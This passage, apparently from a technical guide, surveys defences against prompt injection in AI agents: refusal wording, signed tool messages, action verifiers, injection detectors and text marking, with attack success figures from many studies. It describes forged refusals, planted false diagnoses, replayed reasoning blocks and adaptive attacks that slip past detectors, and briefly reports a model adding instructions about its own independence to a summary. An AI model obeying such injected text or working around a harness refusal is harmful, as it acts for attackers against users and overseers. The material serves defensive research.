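These rules would be easier to apply if the agent knew where a message came from. Harness developers and researchers have several ways to establish this, and each proves something different.

#### Separate message roles

A harness can put its refusals in a role that tool results never have, such as the developer role. A web page can't set its own role, so a forged refusal on the page would still arrive as a tool result. Ordinary code can check the role reliably, but role confusion makes it less certain that the model will act on the difference.

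Moving a refusal that contains quoted text also creates a risk. If a harness blocks a form and quotes the form's title, the website's owner can write a few words in the developer role. The Model Spec gives quoted text no authority in any message, and OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted text in a marked block or a structured format such as JSON. A simpler solution is to leave the title in the tool result and put only the harness's own words in the developer role.

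Message roles may be lost in a long session. When the harness compacts the conversation, a model writes a summary that can mix the user's words with text from tool results. The summary can also contain instructions that nobody gave. In September 2026, according to Willison, OpenAI reported that a model in training had added instructions about its own identity and independence to a summary of a programming task. OpenAI saw no effect on the model's later work and described such cases as extremely rare. Still, the harness should copy the user's and developer's instructions into the new context word for word, so that they don't depend on the summary.

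The harness can prove the origin of its own refusals even more directly, from its log. It could give the agent a tool that lists recent blocks and current permissions. If someone emailed the agent claiming that the harness had forbidden a step, the agent could use the tool to check.

#### Signed tool messages

The log doesn't help with messages from outside tools, and an agent may use dozens of these. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) examined an early version of MCP and found that it did not authenticate individual messages. A server could even request a response from the model through the application and supply text in the user role. None of the three applications checked showed users that such text came from a server.

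Maloyan and Namiot propose an extension called AttestMCP. Each server gets a certificate stating its identity and what it may do. The server attaches to every message a code computed from the message and a secret key. The application repeats the calculation, and the codes match only if the sender had the key and nobody altered the message in transit. A timestamp and a single-use number prevent an attacker from recording a genuine message and resending it later. AttestMCP also marks text that servers submit for the model to answer, and it requires the user's permission before data passes from one server to another.

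In 847 test scenarios with three older models, attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with ordinary MCP and 12.4% with AttestMCP. Maloyan and Namiot tested all of AttestMCP's protections together, so it is unclear how much the authentication contributed. Much of the improvement may come from the limits on data passing between servers. The success rate for attacks that spread from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. The paper gives the same 8.7% for complete isolation between servers, which reduced the share of tasks agents finished from 94.2% to 61.8%. For AttestMCP's default setting, which asks the user, the paper gives 31.7%. A team that uses the default may therefore get less protection than the 12.4% figure suggests, and that figure already assumes that users read each request carefully.

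A valid signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show who wrote the text it quotes. With AttestMCP, Sentry's server would have correctly signed the attacker's false error report. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge this limit and attribute most of the attacks that still succeeded to content that legitimate servers had retrieved.

Another limit is that the harness, not the model, checks the signature. If the harness passes the result to the model as text, a forger can imitate that text too. The harness can make better use of the result in code, for example by withholding any message that fails the check.

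A genuine message can also turn up in the wrong place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return some of their models' hidden reasoning to applications in encrypted blocks, which the applications send back later in the conversation. Willison describes research from August 2026 in which people could move a block to another user's conversation or to another model from the same company. Models were much more likely to follow instructions inside such a block. After the researchers reported the attacks, they could no longer carry them out. Proof of origin should therefore cover a message's conversation and tool call as well as its sender.

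For now, few teams can rely on signatures from outside suppliers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) reports that public MCP servers publish no attestation (a signed statement that an application can check). It proposes a signed document that the application verifies before admitting a server. In a test, this check rejected more than 21,000 tool names that a model had invented to get past it. The paper argues that only the owner of the MCP specification can establish a common format, because one company's software can't interpret a document in another company's format. In the meantime, a team can sign messages between its own tools and harness.

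#### Checking before acting

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, leave aside the question of who wrote a message. Their system checks whether the agent's next action fits the user's request. It works roughly as follows:

1. A model derives limits from the user's request alone. For a travel booking, these might allow only travel tools and payments to merchants.
2. The system rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, leaving out commands and false urgency.
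3. The agent drafts several possible courses of action without carrying them out.
4. A verifier, which is also a language model, compares each draft with the limits and judges whether the request calls for it. If a draft fails, the agent tries another.

The rewriting in the second step resembles the restyling by Ye and colleagues, but here it is used as a defence. The rewriting seems to help, since of all the attacks through tools on the model Qwen3-max, 8% succeeded against the full system, 24% without the rewriting and 45% without the verifier.

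Lin and colleagues report separate results for 150 attacks in which a malicious tool returned a fake error with a recovery procedure. They counted a task as completed only if the agent did what the user wanted and the attack failed. CaMeL is an older defence that fixes the agent's plan in advance. MELON re-runs the agent with part of its input masked to find suspicious tool calls.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, Qwen3-max | Tasks completed, Qwen3-max | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
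|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 49% | 9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| MELON | 12% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| VIGIL | 3% | 15% | 3% | 13% |

VIGIL stopped nearly all the attacks but rescued few of the tasks. On Qwen3-max, 5 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks, which leaves 123 of the 150 cases in which neither the attacker nor the user got what they wanted. The undefended agent completed only 20, so VIGIL is not to blame for most of the lost work. An attacker who mainly wants to stop the agent would be satisfied with any row of the table. (Without a defence, instructions in successful results worked slightly more often than those in errors, on both models. The cases were not matched, but this is another reason to doubt that errors have a special power over agents.)

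Without an attack, agents completed fewer ordinary tasks when using VIGIL, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the model. Qwen3-max fell from 80% to 74%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 65% to 41%. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger drop to an overly conservative verifier. A team would need to measure the drop on its own model before adopting such a system.

VIGIL probably works best when the request is narrow. A payment to a stranger clearly doesn't belong in a hotel search, but almost any repair could fit a request to fix a failing service. The rewriting step removes commands but keeps factual content, so it would also keep a false diagnosis. The verifier would then need evidence that the attacker had not written to check whether the remedy was technically right.

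## Writing a refusal that is hard to misuse

The refusals an agent receives come from the team's own harness, while outsiders write much of what else it reads. The team can choose every fixed word in a refusal and decide what other text to include.

### How existing products return a refusal

When the guard classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as a tool result. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the refusal gives the reason for the block and tells the agent to respect the boundary in good faith and look for a safer path instead of a way around the block. Anthropic wanted the agent to carry on because the classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the false positive rate was 0.4%, or about one call in 250. If each mistake ended the session, long tasks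 would be impractical. The agent instead retries once after a mistake and usually finds another way, though Anthropic doesn't say how often.

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, describes a similar arrangement in Codex. The agent receives the reviewing model's rationale and is told that it must not pursue the same outcome through a workaround or indirect execution. It may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it should stop and ask the user. Codex reports reviewer timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Without that distinction, an agent could abandon a harmless step because the reviewer was slow.

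Users and companies can also add their own checks, called hooks, which the harness runs before a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook can block a call either by returning a decision and a reason in separate fields, or by exiting with a particular code and writing the reason to its error output. In the second case, Claude receives that text as the tool's error, after a prefix that names the event, the tool and the hook's command. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the same two methods for Codex, with the same field names. In both products, whoever writes the hook also writes the refusal, and may copy the blocked command into it.

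Users can also set Claude Code to block an action when a hook crashes, and the refusal then includes the hook's error output. Exceptions often contain the value that caused them, so this output needs a row in the inventory too.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't govern any of these refusals, because the harness blocks the call before a server receives it. A server can also refuse a call itself, for instance because an account lacks permission. MCP has no separate category for this, so the server would normally return a tool execution error. The specification requires servers to sanitise their outputs but doesn't explain how.

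### The conflict over detail

An agent that knows why the harness blocked a step can often change the step. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of the refusals it received. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer saw 720 and blocked 7. The agent continued by a safer route in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in 3. Trębacz and colleagues credit the rationale with helping the agent continue, but they report no comparison with refusals that gave no reason, so how much it helped is unknown.

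Detail in a refusal can also harm the user. The stated reason often quotes whatever the harness blocked, such as a file name or a web address, and an outsider may have chosen those words. The agent has some reason to distrust the same words in a web page, but in a refusal they are part of a message from the harness, which the agent ought to respect.

The reason given for a refusal can also reveal information. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, points out that a refusal may confirm that a record exists and is protected, and that a stated reason may reveal what kind of record it is. An agent under an attacker's influence could later pass this on in a message that contains no protected data. An outsider who sees enough refusals may also learn what the safeguard checks.

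How much this matters depends on what the outsider can already find out. OpenAI publishes Auto-review's default policy with the Codex source code, and anyone with Claude Code can print the default rules of auto mode, so a refusal that names one of these general rules reveals little. Facts about a particular installation are more sensitive, such as which records exist or what triggers a company's own rules. It therefore seems reasonable for a refusal to name a public rule but leave out private facts.

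### Six choices

#### Fixed wording or text generated by a model

A reviewer can read every fixed sentence before release, and an outsider can't change it. But fixed sentences only fit the cases their author foresaw. If the harness blocks a long command under a general rule against uploads, the agent may not be able to tell which part broke the rule.

A model that writes the reason for a refusal can explain the particular case, but it can also repeat text it has read. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own prose. Anthropic removed the tool results mainly to keep hostile text from swaying the decision. Removing them should also keep most outsiders' text out of the stated reason, although a file name inside a tool call can still get through. The Codex reviewer receives relevant tool outputs, so its rationale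 could repeat or paraphrase an outsider's text. This is an inference from the two designs, not a reported attack.

As a compromise, the reviewing model can pick a category from a fixed list, and the harness can show the agent the matching sentence. The model's free-form explanation can go to the user instead. The agent would lose some useful detail, and nobody seems to have measured how much.

#### A code in its own field or free prose

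A code such as "destination read-only" leaves no room for an attacker to insert text, and ordinary software can act on it without interpreting prose. MCP has no standard field for such a code when a tool fails. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) collected 21 failures from ten MCP servers and recorded what a program could learn from each result. Using only the typed fields, a program could recognise 18 of them as failures and choose a broad response to 8, but it could not identify the specific cause of any. The prose gave the cause in 19 cases. The sample included no rate limits, timeouts or half-finished operations, for which a code might be most useful.

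Mehan also tested whether a code helps a model. Mehan gave two small models each version of each failure message five times, and each time they chose a response, such as correcting the request or logging in. The table shows how often they chose the response Mehan considered best.

| Message | Llama 3.2 (3.2 billion parameters) | Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original failure | 42 of 105 | 6 of 105 |
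| With a code for the cause | 39 of 105 | 5 of 105 |
| With the code and the best response in a field | 95 of 105 | 39 of 105 |
| With the cause and the best response in a sentence | 105 of 105 | 30 of 105 |

The code alone helped neither model. The last two versions contained the answer, so, as Mehan notes, they mostly measured whether the model followed it. The models only named a response and never carried out a repair. Larger models may well get more from a bare code, but this test gives no reason to replace the explanation with a code.

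The code is probably more useful to the harness. With a code, the harness could retry a call after a timeout without involving the model, and never retry a call that a policy had blocked. Mehan proposes this division, with checked fields for the software and an explanation for models and people. A prototype handled all 21 cases as intended, but it has not been tested against hostile servers or with other developers' software. A code from an outside server may be false, so the harness should compare it with the information it already has. A team needs no standard for its own refusals, because it controls both the sender and the recipient.

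#### Repeating the blocked input or using an identifier

The agent rarely needs a refusal to repeat the blocked input, because it wrote the call and the harness returns the refusal as the result of that call. People reading a log like to see the two together, but repeating the input mainly puts a second copy of an outsider's words where the agent gives them more weight.

An identifier such as "file-3" avoids this. The Model Context Protocol specification gives similar advice about the handles that servers issue for things like shopping baskets. Handles should be opaque, because callers may try to guess ones that encode internal structure. The server should also check the caller's permission each time instead of treating the handle as proof of access.

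Using an identifier in the refusal doesn't remove the file name from the context, since the agent probably read it in a folder listing first. A stricter design replaces the name from the start. In one pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the planning model sees only a symbol, and ordinary software inserts the real value when it calls the tool. This prevents the planner from following instructions in the name, but also from using the name to sort the files.

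If a refusal has to quote something, the harness can limit the damage. When a hook adds text to Claude's context, Claude Code neutralises any copy of the tag that marks its own reminders, so the added text can't end the marked passage early. It also cuts text of more than 10,000 characters to a preview of up to 2,000, according to Anthropic. A false explanation fits easily into 2,000 characters, so a team that quotes file names should set a much lower limit.

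#### A full reason or a category

The category given in a refusal needs only enough detail for the agent to choose its next step. "Blocked by policy", "reviewer unavailable" and "needs the user's approval" call for different next steps, so the agent should be able to tell them apart. The agent usually doesn't need to know which of twenty rules matched, although the person who has to correct a false positive does.

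The harness can send the user the details that the refusal leaves out. Hooks in Claude Code and Codex can return a message for the user alongside the reason for the agent. The details should also go into a log that the agent can't open, because leaving them out of the refusal achieves little if the agent can read them there.

Even an error's category can reveal too much, as when "permission denied" confirms that a record exists. The harness can return the same error for protected and missing records, which is an old practice in web services. But an honest agent that mistypes a name then can't tell that the record doesn't exist, so this is worth doing only where a record's existence is itself sensitive.

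#### Naming an alternative or none

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell the agent to find a safer path without naming one. This leaves the choice to the agent, which has more information about the task than the harness does. Naming a specific alternative saves the agent from searching for one, but only if the agent can carry it out. Xu and Wu's agents completed far fewer tasks when an error message recommended a command they could not run.

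An outsider who can trigger a refusal can also choose when the agent sees the alternative suggested in it, so that alternative should be harmless in every situation where the refusal can occur. Reading a file instead of changing it is usually a safe suggestion, but switching off the check or using another account is not. The harness can test the suggested step against its own permission rules before printing it, and should never copy the step from quoted text.

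"Ask the user" is a good default when a user is present. GitHub advises developers using its Copilot software kit to give helpful reasons so that users understand why something was blocked, and its sample reason includes a request to describe what they want to accomplish. A person can answer that request, but it's unclear what an agent running overnight should do with it.

Telling an agent not to work around a refusal matters most where enforcement has gaps. OpenAI warns that Codex can often do equivalent work through a tool path that its hooks don't cover. A team that wants to rule out an action should block those other paths in code too.

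#### The message's role

A refusal can go in the tool result, next to the call it concerns, or in the developer role, which gives more authority to the refusal and to any text it quotes. Codex uses the developer role for some harness text. At the start of a session, it adds a hook's plain output as developer context. When a user overrides a block, it adds a developer-role marker that approves that exact action for one retry. A team that copies this design should identify the action by number instead of quoting it, because the action may contain an outsider's text.

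The tone of a refusal matters whichever message role carries it. Anthropic advises hook authors to write added context as facts about the project, not as system commands. Commands that seem to come from outside the conversation can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection, and Claude then shows the text to the user instead of using it. The advice is about context added by hooks, but it probably applies to the reasons in refusals too. For example, "The archive is read-only" is harder to mistake for an attack than "Stop all work on the archive".

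### Withholding exception text

The same conflict arises when a program crashes on an outsider's data. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes CaMeL, a design that uses two separate models. The planner writes a program from the user's request and never reads untrusted text, while the second model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. If the program fails, the planner needs the error details to correct it. But a typical exception quotes the value it could not convert, so if the program expected a date and found a customer's comment, the error message would pass that comment to the planner.

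CaMeL therefore censors error text that depends on untrusted data before the planner sees it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL as a whole has no formal proof of soundness. They also report that turning on its policy checks roughly halved the number of banking tasks it completed in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. That drop reflects all the policy checks together, and no published measurement seems to isolate the effect of withholding error text.

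Raw exception text may be less useful to a planner than a short explanation of what was missing. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) offers some indirect evidence from a system built for privacy. A large cloud model, the planner, writes the program before seeing any data, and a small model on the user's device reads the private data. When the program fails, the planner receives the traceback, which may contain the user's data. Yet the paper attributes some of the system's remaining errors to how little the planner learns from a failure, especially when the small model can't find the requested information.

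The paper describes a planned feature, not yet built, in which the small model writes such explanations without repeating the data. This would be riskier with hostile data, because text that misleads the small model could also influence its explanation. It would be safer to have the model choose from a fixed list of causes, such as "value missing", "wrong type" and "several matches". An attacker who controlled the model could then make it pick the wrong cause, but could not add any words. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a similar limit on what isolated models may return, such as only a number or a yes or no.

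Even a refusal with no text reveals that something failed. Garby and colleagues show that whether CaMeL's policy blocks an attempt can depend on private data, and that CaMeL's tracking doesn't cover its retry loop. Each blocked attempt reveals very little, but the leaks can add up over repeated attempts. Better wording can't prevent this, which is one reason to limit retries.

### Tracking provenance through a failure

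Later designs label the error text instead of only hiding it. In LLMbda, a language by Garby and colleagues, every value has a label that marks whether it is untrusted or secret. A conversation with a model takes on the labels of everything sent in it. If an agent reads an exception that contains a stranger's text, the conversation becomes untrusted, and tools can reject calls that depend on it. The program can also examine the exception in a temporary copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. To treat an untrusted value as trusted, the program must include an explicit step, which a reviewer can find.

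On the AgentDojo banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL run without its policy checks, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. The attacks tested the whole system, so we can conclude little from the result about error text in particular. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists several related systems, including Fides, which enforces secrecy and trustworthiness labels while the agent runs, and Agent-Sentry, which tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

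Checking a program before it runs can make a detailed refusal safer. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL by checking the planner's program in advance against rules, such as requiring the user to confirm high-impact actions first. If the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT turns the failed check into structured feedback for the planner. The program has not yet read any outside data, so the feedback can be specific without repeating untrusted text. Runtime checks are still needed because some properties, such as who may read a value, may become known only when the program runs.

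Chinaei's proposed system, ARM, tracks refusals. It reviews every tool call before the call runs and keeps a graph of earlier calls, the data they returned, and the calls it blocked. After a block, ARM links the refusal to the next call and can stop that call if it would send something out, even though no protected data reached the agent. In the paper's three attack scenarios, ARM blocked every attack, while a simpler tracker that ignored refusals missed them all.

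ARM can't detect whether a refusal influenced the agent, so it treats the agent as influenced. This may block harmless calls, and it works poorly with refusals that encourage the agent to continue another way, because the agent's next call is then often an attempt to do so. Three scenarios are too few to show how often harmless calls would be blocked. ARM's rule for mixed sources is easier to adopt. It gives combined text the lowest trust level of any of its sources, so a refusal that quotes a file name supplied by a stranger gets no more trust than the stranger does.

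### Patel and Pai's four proposals

The June 2026 study of instructions inside tool errors ends with four recommendations. Patel and Pai did not test any of them.

Their first proposal is to keep technical error codes separate from help text, much as Mehan suggests. This would let the harness act on the code alone, but a model that reads the help text could still follow an instruction in it. The second is to verify that an error came from the system before the agent trusts it. That would stop some forged messages but would not show that text quoted in genuine ones is trustworthy.

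Another proposal is to flag command words such as "run" or "delete" inside errors. The false positive rate could be high, because many legitimate suggested fixes contain such words, including the linter messages that Lopopolo's team writes for its agents. The filter could also miss false diagnoses like the ones that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs, which don't need to contain a command. It would make more sense for quoted fields, where commands rarely belong, but a placeholder is simpler and more reliable there.

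Patel and Pai want the agent to ask the user whenever an error message contains an instruction. Taken literally, this would interrupt the user even for an error such as "Use a future date." Asking only before steps that change or send something outside the task would keep most of the benefit.

### A blocked file move, rewritten

Suppose a user asks an agent to file this month's supplier invoices. The suppliers upload them to a shared folder and choose the file names. The agent tries to move one invoice to the archive, which is read-only for agents, and the harness blocks the move. Nobody has attacked anything. The refusal reads:

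> Could not move "March invoice (replaces all earlier ones).pdf" to the archive. Rule 14 in the finance settings forbids agents to write there. Change the rule or save the file somewhere else.

A supplier wrote part of this message. The note in brackets may be true, but it now appears in the harness's own message, so the agent might act on it and leave the earlier invoices out of its report. The refusal also reveals where the restriction is stored. Its first suggestion is to weaken the restriction, and its second would let the agent put a financial document almost anywhere.

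The rewritten refusal has separate fields. The last column shows whether the choice rests on a test or only on reasoning.

| Field | Content | Reason for the choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Blocked | The harness sets it, so no outsider can write it | In use in Claude Code and Codex hooks |
| Code | Destination read-only | The harness can sort refusals and avoid pointless retries | Reasoned. In Mehan's test, a code did not help two small models |
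| Call | Call 12 | Identifies the blocked call without quoting it | Reasoned |
| Item | file-3 | Keeps the supplier's words out of the refusal | Reasoned |
| Explanation | The archive is read-only for agents. | Gives the cause in fixed words, without the rule's number or location | Claude Code and Codex give reasons, but neither company reports a comparison with a bare refusal |
| Current state | The file is still in the shared folder. | The agent need not check for a half-finished move | Reasoned. None of Mehan's 21 failures included this |
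| Next step | The agent can file the other invoices and list this one in its report. | Possible with the agent's permissions, and harmless | Partly tested. Xu and Wu showed the harm of impossible advice |
| For the user only | File name, rule and time | Lets a person correct the rule if it is wrong | Both products support such messages. The benefit is reasoned |

The harness puts everything except the last row in the context. When the agent lists file-3 in its report, ordinary code replaces the identifier with the real name before the user sees the report.

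The agent has still read the supplier's file name in the folder listing, and it may need the name to recognise a March invoice. The rewrite only prevents the name from gaining the harness's authority. If the agent doesn't need the names, for example because the accounting system already supplies each invoice's date and supplier, the harness can replace them with identifiers in the listing too.

The team can compare the two refusals by running each from the same saved state, once with ordinary file names and once with names containing a false claim. It should count how many invoices the agent files correctly and how often the claim affects the report. If the agent files fewer invoices with the rewritten refusal when the names are ordinary, the explanation or the next step probably needs more detail, which the team can add in fixed wording.

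## Warning about suspicious content, removing it or withholding it

A refusal blocks an action that the agent tries to take. A harness can also intervene earlier, before the agent reads a tool's result, if a detector finds something in it that looks like an attack. The harness can pass on the full result with a warning, remove the suspect part, or withhold the whole result.

Suppose a coding agent fetches a crash report about a failed import of customer orders. The report names the line of code that failed and quotes a customer's delivery note, and the detector flags the note.

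| Response | What the agent still learns | If the note is hostile | If the note is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on with a warning | Everything, and that a detector suspects the note | The agent may act on it anyway | Little is lost, unless the agent ignores useful text |
| Remove the note | The line that failed | The instruction doesn't reach the agent, if the software removed all of it | The agent may miss the cause, such as an unusual character in the note |
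| Withhold the report | Only that the harness blocked a report | The instruction doesn't reach the agent, but the work may stop | The agent loses the report and perhaps the task |

Warning about suspicious content, removing it and withholding it all rely on the same detector. If the detector misses an attack, the agent reads the hostile text with no warning, whichever response the team has chosen. When the detector flags text, a warning lets the agent decide how to treat it, whereas removing or withholding the text makes the detector's result final.

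### The warning in Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode has a guard classifier that reviews the agent's actions and a separate probe that screens what the agent reads. According to Anthropic, the probe scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before they enter the context. If a result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the harness adds a warning before passing on the whole result. The warning tells the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request.

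Auto mode makes a similar choice for subagents, which are agents that do part of a task and report back. The guard classifier can block a task when the main agent assigns it. It also reviews everything the subagent did when the results come back, because hostile text may have taken over the subagent while it worked. If that history looks suspicious, the harness keeps the results and puts a security warning before them.

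Keeping the results is sensible if the subagent has worked for an hour and the alarm may be false. But reviewing its past actions is a poor way to find omissions. If a planted note persuaded a subagent to omit a failed test from its summary, as in Mikhalev's Cypress experiment, its actions might look normal.

The harness passes on content even when the probe flags it, so an injection that the probe detects can still succeed if the agent disregards the warning. Anthropic therefore overstates the first layer when it argues that the two layers strengthen each other because an injection must evade the probe and then lead to an action that the classifier accepts.

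The most useful number is therefore how often agents disregard the warning, which Anthropic's article doesn't give. Its results cover only the action classifier, with no detection rate or false positive rate for the probe and no comparison of agents with and without the warnings. The July 2026 evaluation by Trajectory Labs tested auto mode as a whole, so it can't isolate the warnings' effect either.

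### Recognising an attack and following it anyway

A warning only helps if the agent stops acting on text it knows is suspect. In Patel and Pai's tests, GPT-5.5 flagged the planted instructions in four of the nine replies where it followed them (44%), but nine replies are too few to show how common this is.

In a much larger experiment, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow injections that they can recognise. The experiment used injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites, placed in rewritten copies of the pages. Fifteen models carried out a user's task on each page and, in a separate test, judged whether the page contained an attack. Models followed an injection in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74%) the same model had flagged the page in the separate test.

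Among the newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 16%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%. Another model judged whether an agent had "followed" an injection, which seems to be a loose measure. When Chen and colleagues instead checked whether the attacker's goal had been met on 1,024 tasks, the unmodified injections succeeded against Sonnet 5 only 2% of the time.

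Nobody told these agents during the task that the page was suspect. The models could recognise an attack when asked about it but often didn't use that ability while doing something else. Warnings could therefore help, because they give the agent a judgement it might not have made itself, but the four GPT-5.5 replies are evidence against relying on them.

#### General warnings in the prompt

Several studies tested a general warning in the agent's instructions, with discouraging results. *CARI* (2026) describes attacks on coding agents through the replies of a compromised backend service. Even when the researchers warned the agents that tool outputs, test failures and diagnostics might contain unsafe instructions, the attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% with GPT-5.4-mini. In the main experiment, which had no warning, the rates were about 96% and 86%.

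A strict policy that restricted whole classes of action lowered these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%. But the agents then completed only 61% and 21% of comparable harmless requests, compared with 100% and 89% under the general warning. The warning had little effect on either harmful or useful behaviour.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found no detectable effect from adding a warning to the prompt of a very small model, which obeyed 18 of 144 injections with the warning and 20 of 144 without it. Tenet reports that a similar warning didn't stop its agents in the Sentry tests either.

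These warnings were present whether or not anything was wrong. A warning attached to a specific suspect result, as in auto mode, contains more information and may work better, but none of these studies tested that.

Results from web pages may also not apply to errors. CARI tested identical text in a project document, in a log, and in the backend's reply to a failing call. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the instruction in 9%, 36% and 93% of trials respectively, and Sonnet 4.5 in 2%, 58% and 98%. There were only 45 trials per model and setting, and text written as repair advice fits a failing call best. But because the wording was the same throughout, this is stronger evidence that an instruction's location affects whether an agent obeys it than Patel and Pai's comparison is. A warning that works on a document might therefore fail on an error.

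### Removing the suspect part with PromptArmor

Models may recognise attacks better when asked about them directly, and *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence built on this idea. A guard model, which can be the same model as the agent, reads each tool result and decides whether it contains an injected instruction. If it does, the guard model copies out the instruction. Ordinary code then searches the result for those words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent receives the rest and continues with the user's task.

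Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They tried each attack in four common phrasings and counted it as successful if any of the four worked.

| Guard model | Clean results flagged | Attacks missed | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% | 72.0% |
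| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.08% | 76.4% |

GPT-4.1 fell for more than half of the attacks when it was the agent but missed only about one in 770 when it was the guard. The agent also completed more tasks with a good guard than with none, because it no longer did the attacker's work instead. With GPT-3.5 as the guard, it completed fewer tasks than with no guard, which suggests that the guard's frequent mistakes disrupted more work than the attacks did.

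The guard model's size also affected its accuracy. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results when it answered at once and missed 76% of attacks when it reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family made almost no mistakes in either mode.

#### Tests with other attacks

Shi and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that revised its message templates according to how well they worked against PromptArmor. The five best templates succeeded 0.34% of the time against PromptArmor. Without any defence, they succeeded in only 37% of cases, compared with 70% for templates developed against undefended agents. The search may simply have found weak attacks, and a better search might find ones that succeed more often.

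Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, later tested PromptArmor on rewritten versions of 40 AgentDojo attacks. None of the original attacks still worked on a recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, even without a defence. Each rewritten attack fit the topic of the user's request, took effect only under a stated condition, and altered the content of the agent's work without changing which tools it used. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 of 40 cases without a defence and in 3 of 40 with PromptArmor, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.31). The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with a small detector that let through the same number of attacks.

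These attacks were new, but they did not adapt to PromptArmor. More generally, *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading defences remain vulnerable to attacks that use feedback from the defence. It also reports that defending is fundamentally difficult when the injected task resembles the user's own.

That difficulty matters a lot for feedback messages because a suggested fix usually resembles what the user asked for. PromptArmor's guard checks for text that reads like an instruction, has a harmful aim, or conflicts with the user's task. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs would probably show none of these signs. DataSentinel missed most of those diagnoses and has a similar limit. According to Breitinger and colleagues, it inserts its own instruction and raises an alarm only if the text overrides that instruction.

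#### Gaps left by the deletion

Deleting text can also mislead the agent. PromptArmor's code allows any characters between the words it searches for, so if the guard model copied out two separate fragments, the code could in principle delete everything between them, including a line the agent needed. A fixed marker in place of the deleted text would at least show the agent that something is missing. The harness can log the original for the user, as it can with details left out of a refusal.

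### Withholding the whole result

Chen and colleagues tested the strictest response, withholding the page, with their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard. It checked each page before the agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, could read it. If the detector flagged a page, the harness replaced it with a notice that the content had been blocked, and the agent continued the task.

The detector caught 94.5% of the pages with unmodified injections. An automated attacker then revised each injection up to 64 times, using feedback from the agent's behaviour.

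| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

Withholding content worked when the detector flagged it, but a persistent attacker usually found a version that the detector did not flag. Of the 862 attacks that eventually succeeded against the protected agent, 848 used pages the detector had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the harness had blocked the page. Some of these were meant to disrupt the task, and blocking the page could itself do that.

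The detector flagged 71 of the 1,024 clean pages, and the agent completed 68 fewer tasks, nearly the largest loss that 71 false alarms could cause. Each task depended on its page, so losing the page usually meant failing the task. An agent comparing ten search results would lose much less if the harness withheld one of them.

The user should see a list of what the harness has withheld, because an outsider can set off the detector on purpose to hide a document. Ordinary code can add this list to the agent's report, so that it appears even if the agent doesn't mention it.

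### Marking all outside text

A harness can avoid false alarms by marking all outside text instead of trying to detect attacks. The best-known method is spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), tested it on GPT-3.5 and other models of that time. The harness can put special symbols before and after the outside text, place a symbol between all its words, or encode the whole text. In each case, the system message explains the marking and tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

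Instructions alone, without marking the text, had almost no effect on GPT-3.5. Putting symbols at the beginning and end of the text roughly halved the attack success rate, and putting them between the words reduced it from about 50% to 3% when the model was summarising documents. Encoding the text reduced it to zero on the same task but made GPT-3.5 worse at ordinary language tasks. The 1,000 attacks were all variations on a simple demand to reply with a single keyword.

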